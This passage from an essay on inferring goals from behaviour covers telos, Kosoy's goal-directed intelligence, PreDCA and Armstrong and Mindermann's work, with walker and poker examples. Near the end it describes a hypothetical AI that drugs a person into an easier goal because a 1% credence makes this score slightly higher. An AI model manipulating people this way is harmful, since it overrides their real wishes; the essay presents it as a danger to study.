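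Behavior complexity is the length of the shortest program that turns the agent's past inputs and actions into its next action. The length of a goal has two parts. The first is the program for the utility function U. The second, called specification complexity, is the number of bits needed to pick out the agent's policy from all the policies that are optimal for U:

specification complexity = −log2 P(π | π is optimal for U)

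Here policies with shorter programs are more probable. The agent's telos, from the Greek word for purpose, is then

telos = (behavior complexity + C) − (length of U + specification complexity)

where C is the number of bits needed to turn a program for the behavior into a bespoke goal, and U is the goal with the smallest total.

We can adapt this to the walker by using the route-finder as the planner and setting C to 30 bits, as before. The first part of the formula is then 82 bits, and the goals compare as follows (leaving out the few bits needed to state the empty goal):

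| Goal | Length of U | Specification | Total | Saving compared with 82 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 52 | 52 | 30 |
| Bespoke | 82 | 0 | 82 | 0 |
| Red | 2 | 0 | 2 | 80 |

Every policy is optimal for the empty goal, so picking out the walker's policy takes all 52 bits of its program. The bespoke goal fully determines the policy but is long, and red wins easily. The walker's telos is therefore 80 bits. Of these, 30 come from C, which every agent gets, and the other 50 are the most that the bound allows.

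Telos also excludes the negated goal, because a shortest route to red is not an optimal way of staying away from red. This exclusion relies on the assumption that the agent is a perfect optimizer. The short-sighted walker from the last section makes a wrong move in 800 of 10,000 cells, so its policy is not optimal for red, and red is not a candidate. The policy takes 60 bits (40 for the marker, the route-finding rule and the limit on how far it looks, plus 20 for instructions). The empty goal then needs 60 bits and the bespoke goal 90, so the empty goal wins unless some other short goal makes all 800 wrong moves optimal.

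A commenter on the essay raised a different problem. If an agent always moves from state A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A, no ranking of the three states makes every move an improvement. The essay's author replied that a utility function can score the whole history of inputs and actions, so it can give higher scores to histories in which B follows A. This gives every agent a goal, but only because bespoke goals are allowed, and only the comparison of lengths can then exclude them.

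The essay places a pocket calculator at the low end of the scale, because the goal "give the right answer" is as complicated as what the calculator does. People are somewhere in the middle. An imagined AI built to make as many paperclips as possible is at the high end, because its behavior is enormously complicated for such a short goal.

The bound makes this last example doubtful. A program that tries every plan and keeps the one with the most expected paperclips is short, however long it takes to run, so the gap between behavior and goal can be large only if no program can do the planning. The essay's planner meets that condition because it forms its expectations by Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the observations and gives shorter ones more weight. No program can carry out this method. But a real paperclip machine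 would fall short of the ideal somewhere, and its official goal would have to make those lapses optimal too.

### Favoring goals that are hard to achieve

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, asks how complicated a policy has to be to do as well as the agent does. In her definition, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a goal U and beliefs ζ such that

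K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + g

for every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as π. Here ζ₀ is the prior used in Solomonoff induction, and D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) measures in bits how far the agent's beliefs depart from it.

The empty goal gives a g of about zero, because every policy does equally well by it, including "always go left", which has a very short program. The bespoke goal does no better, because it is about as long as the policy. In a discussion of the definition, someone pointed out that turning a policy into a goal adds only a few bits, and asked whether such a small overhead could separate goal-directed policies from others. Kosoy answered that she requires the goal to be much shorter than the policy, which a bespoke goal never is.

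If the walker's beliefs add no bits because everyone shares the map, red gives it a g of 52 − 2 = 50 bits, again the most that the bound allows. Kosoy's definition can give higher values because the beliefs ζ₀ add no bits, even though no program can compute them. A policy could then have an infinite g, which Kosoy calls perfectly goal-directed, but no program could carry it out. Counting computing time as well as length also gets around the bound, since describing a clever policy as an exhaustive search takes few bits but the search takes a long time to run.

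*PreDCA* outlines how Kosoy would use a related measure to let an AI work out what its user wants. The name stands for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. The probability that an agent has goal U is

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[a random policy does at least as well by U as the agent]

Let g(U) now stand for −log2 of the chance in the denominator. Taking logarithms gives

log2 Pr[U] = g(U) − K(U) + constant

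so an extra bit in the goal is worth adding only if it at least halves the share of random policies that do as well as the agent. The K(U) term is there to exclude hypotheses such as a table whose goal is to be exactly the table it is. *PreDCA* also uses g(U) − K(U) to measure how much of an agent something is.

### How should we draw the random policies?

To score goals for the two walkers on a 100-by-100 grid, we judge each policy by the number of cells where it makes the best move for the goal. As before, each cell has one best move. A uniform prior gives each of the 2^20,000 policies the same probability, so a random policy is equally likely to make any of the four moves in each cell. A simplicity prior gives a policy whose shortest program takes K bits a probability of about 2^(−K). We allow 10 bits for the minus sign in the negated goal.

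| Goal | Perfect walker, uniform prior | Short-sighted walker, uniform prior | Short-sighted walker, simplicity prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bespoke | 19,918 | 19,910 | −30 |
| Red | 19,998 | 14,714 | about 50 |
| Negated red | −12 | −12 | −12 |

For the perfect walker, only one of the 2^20,000 policies does as well as the walker on either red or the bespoke goal, and red wins because its description is 80 bits shorter. For the short-sighted walker, about 2^5,284 policies make at most 800 wrong moves on the way to red, so g(red) falls to 14,716. Still only one policy does as well as the walker on the bespoke goal, which now wins by more than 5,000 bits.

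Suppose we build the bespoke goal one cell at a time. Rewarding the walker's own move in one more cell makes a random policy four times less likely to do as well, which raises the score by 2 bits. If the goal had to list each move, the extra 2 bits of length would cancel this gain. But the goal can contain the 60-bit program for the walker's policy instead, so it takes about 90 bits no matter how many cells it covers. Its score passes that of the empty goal after 45 cells and that of red after about 7,400. For a person, the equivalent goal would be "do exactly what this brain would do". Its length is limited by the complexity of the brain, while the chance of matching it by luck shrinks with every new situation.

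The uniform prior favors the bespoke goal when the mistakes are systematic, which is when an observer most needs to tell a bias from a preference. If the short-sighted walker's 800 wrong moves had no pattern, the bespoke goal would have to list them, and red would win by about 93 bits.

A simplicity prior removes the bespoke goal's advantage. The chance of drawing the short-sighted walker's policy is now about 2^(−60), so no goal can have a g above 60 bits, and the bespoke goal scores 60 − 90 = −30. For red, the perfect route-finder does at least as well as the walker and has a 52-bit program. If no much shorter program does as well as the walker, the chance of drawing a policy that does is close to 2^(−52), and red scores about 50. Extra clauses that reward the walker's own moves stop helping once they identify its program.

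The drawback is that the bound applies again. For any goal U, the best policy has a program at most 50 bits longer than U, so a random draw does at least as well as the agent with a probability of at least 2^(−(K(U) + 50)). No goal can therefore score above 50. A score of 50 still means odds of about a quadrillion to one against the empty goal, but the cap leaves little room to distinguish between serious goals. If a person's policy takes 10,000 bits, goals of very different lengths could all score close to 50.

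The negated goal loses under either prior, because nearly every random policy avoids red better than the walker does. This assumes that agents are better than chance at getting what they want. If the office worker disliked the café and kept planning against her own interests, the rule would assign her the wrong goal.

### Would a capable enough agent have a definite goal?

Kosoy conjectured that intelligent agents have well-defined goals and beliefs, which she presented as opposed to Armstrong's thesis that behavior alone cannot reveal preferences. In her formal version, given a goal U, some beliefs and a tolerance ε, there is a threshold for g. If a policy passes this threshold for both U and a rival goal, the best policy for the rival comes within ε of the best possible result for U. A helper who picked the wrong one of these two goals would then do almost no harm.

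A critic objected that two different utility functions could have the same optimal policy, so the conjecture would not let an observer infer U. Kosoy replied that the observer only needs to produce behavior that serves U, not find U itself. She added that she thought her formal statement was false, though another version might work.

Even a corrected version would not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the theorem allows any planner, while Kosoy considers only goals that the agent pursues well. The corrected version also might not cover people. Every agent that a program can imitate has a finite g, and Kosoy suspects that the goal of such an agent is somewhat ambiguous. She thinks an AI could probably settle the ambiguity arbitrarily or by being cautious. That would be harmless if the remaining goals were all close to each other, which the conjecture was supposed to establish.

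### Restricting the planner

Another approach is to rule out trivial pairs directly, by limiting which planners and goals can go together. Limiting only the length of the goal doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, whose goal is empty, and limiting only the planner doesn't exclude the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, whose planners are very short.

Some people have suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the goal and the planner should have similar lengths. This requirement excludes all three pairs but allows blends of them. One blend divides the office worker's trips by where she starts. On trips from the office, her planner ignores the reward and returns her usual choice. On trips from the library, she is perfectly rational and wants to do whatever she does. We can choose the dividing line so that the goal and the planner split the information in any proportion. Armstrong and Mindermann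 see no reason to expect a reasonable pair to be simpler than such a blend. They add that most such suggestions come from a wish to escape their result rather than from a principled view of what planners and rewards are.

An observer can instead specify what the planner does, for example by requiring it to be a route-finder that makes occasional errors. The empty goal then does badly because it makes all moves equally good, so each of the 10,000 moves takes 2 bits. The negated goal fails because it predicts the wrong moves. But for the short-sighted walker, the goal of red plus a list of 800 errors takes about 5,300 bits, while the bespoke goal takes about 103 and leaves no errors. If we add short sight to the list of permitted planners, red takes about 23 bits and wins. (All three totals include stating the number of errors and leave out the route-finding rule.) So restricting the planner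 excludes the bespoke goal only if the list includes the agent's actual biases, or if the observer's language can't express bespoke goals. The learned planners of Shah and colleagues need no list, but they rest on other assumptions about the agent.

Stronger assumptions let an observer infer more. If we assume only that a learning agent's regret shrinks, we can infer only its preferred actions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that if the agent is Boltzmann-rational, we can also bound the largest error in the inferred reward, and the bound depends on how often the agent visits each state. Preferred actions alone may not be enough for a helper, who needs a reward that still leads to good behavior in a different environment.

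Arghal and colleagues describe an even more demanding case, based on work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh. Behavior can in principle identify a goal if the observer sees everything, the agent is a perfect maximizer that generalizes perfectly to new environments, and the observer can design those environments. For instance, if we put a wall across the walker's usual route, a walker rewarded for its old moves would walk into the wall, while one trying to reach red would go around it. This test rules out the bespoke goal only if goals aren't allowed to depend on which environment the agent is in. People also aren't perfect maximizers.

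### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions about the reward or the planner, which no observation of behavior could establish. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. An agent's policy is a fact about what it does, and its reward function determines what it ought to do, so connecting them requires a further premise. People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person went wrong, even though the theorem applies to human observers too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity.

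They illustrate one possible assumption with the poker hand from the last section, in which Alice calls either because she wants Bob's money or because she wants to flatter him by losing. They write two short programs that Alice could be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if the chance is below 50%. Both programs call in this hand, but someone reading the code can tell which one Alice would run if she wanted the money.

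Reading the code this way assumes that a variable named "P_win" holds an estimate of Alice's chance of winning. A programmer could have given it a misleading name, and nothing in a brain is named, so an observer would need a way to decide which brain activity stands for what. The observer must also assume that Alice picks the action she expects to serve her goal. Otherwise the program that calls when she is likely to win could belong to someone who wants to lose but picks actions she expects to work against that goal. With both assumptions, the observer can exclude the empty, bespoke and negated goals for this hand, but the length of the code plays no part in excluding them.

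Manipulation also requires a normative assumption. Suppose a drug would make a person pursue some new goal. Her full policy includes what she would do after taking it, and several accounts fit that policy exactly. She may always have wanted to pursue the new goal if she took the drug, or the drug may have overridden what she wants. Most people would choose the second account, and an AI that helps her needs to choose it with great confidence.

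Armstrong and Mindermann show why a little doubt about a person's real goal can be dangerous. Suppose her real goal currently scores 0.50 on a scale from −1 to 1. The AI could give her a drug that makes her pursue a goal so easy that it scores a full 1, while her real goal drops only to 0.498. If the AI assigns a 1% probability to the new goal being genuine, the drug has an expected value of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.498 = 0.503, slightly more than leaving her alone. The AI can also choose which new goal to induce, so it can look for one that gives the drug the higher expected value.

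People's shared assumptions also vary more than their everyday agreement suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which the psychologist Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people break the standard rules of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. An AI that took its normative assumptions from people's judgments could infer different goals from the same behavior, depending on whom it asked and what they had just heard.
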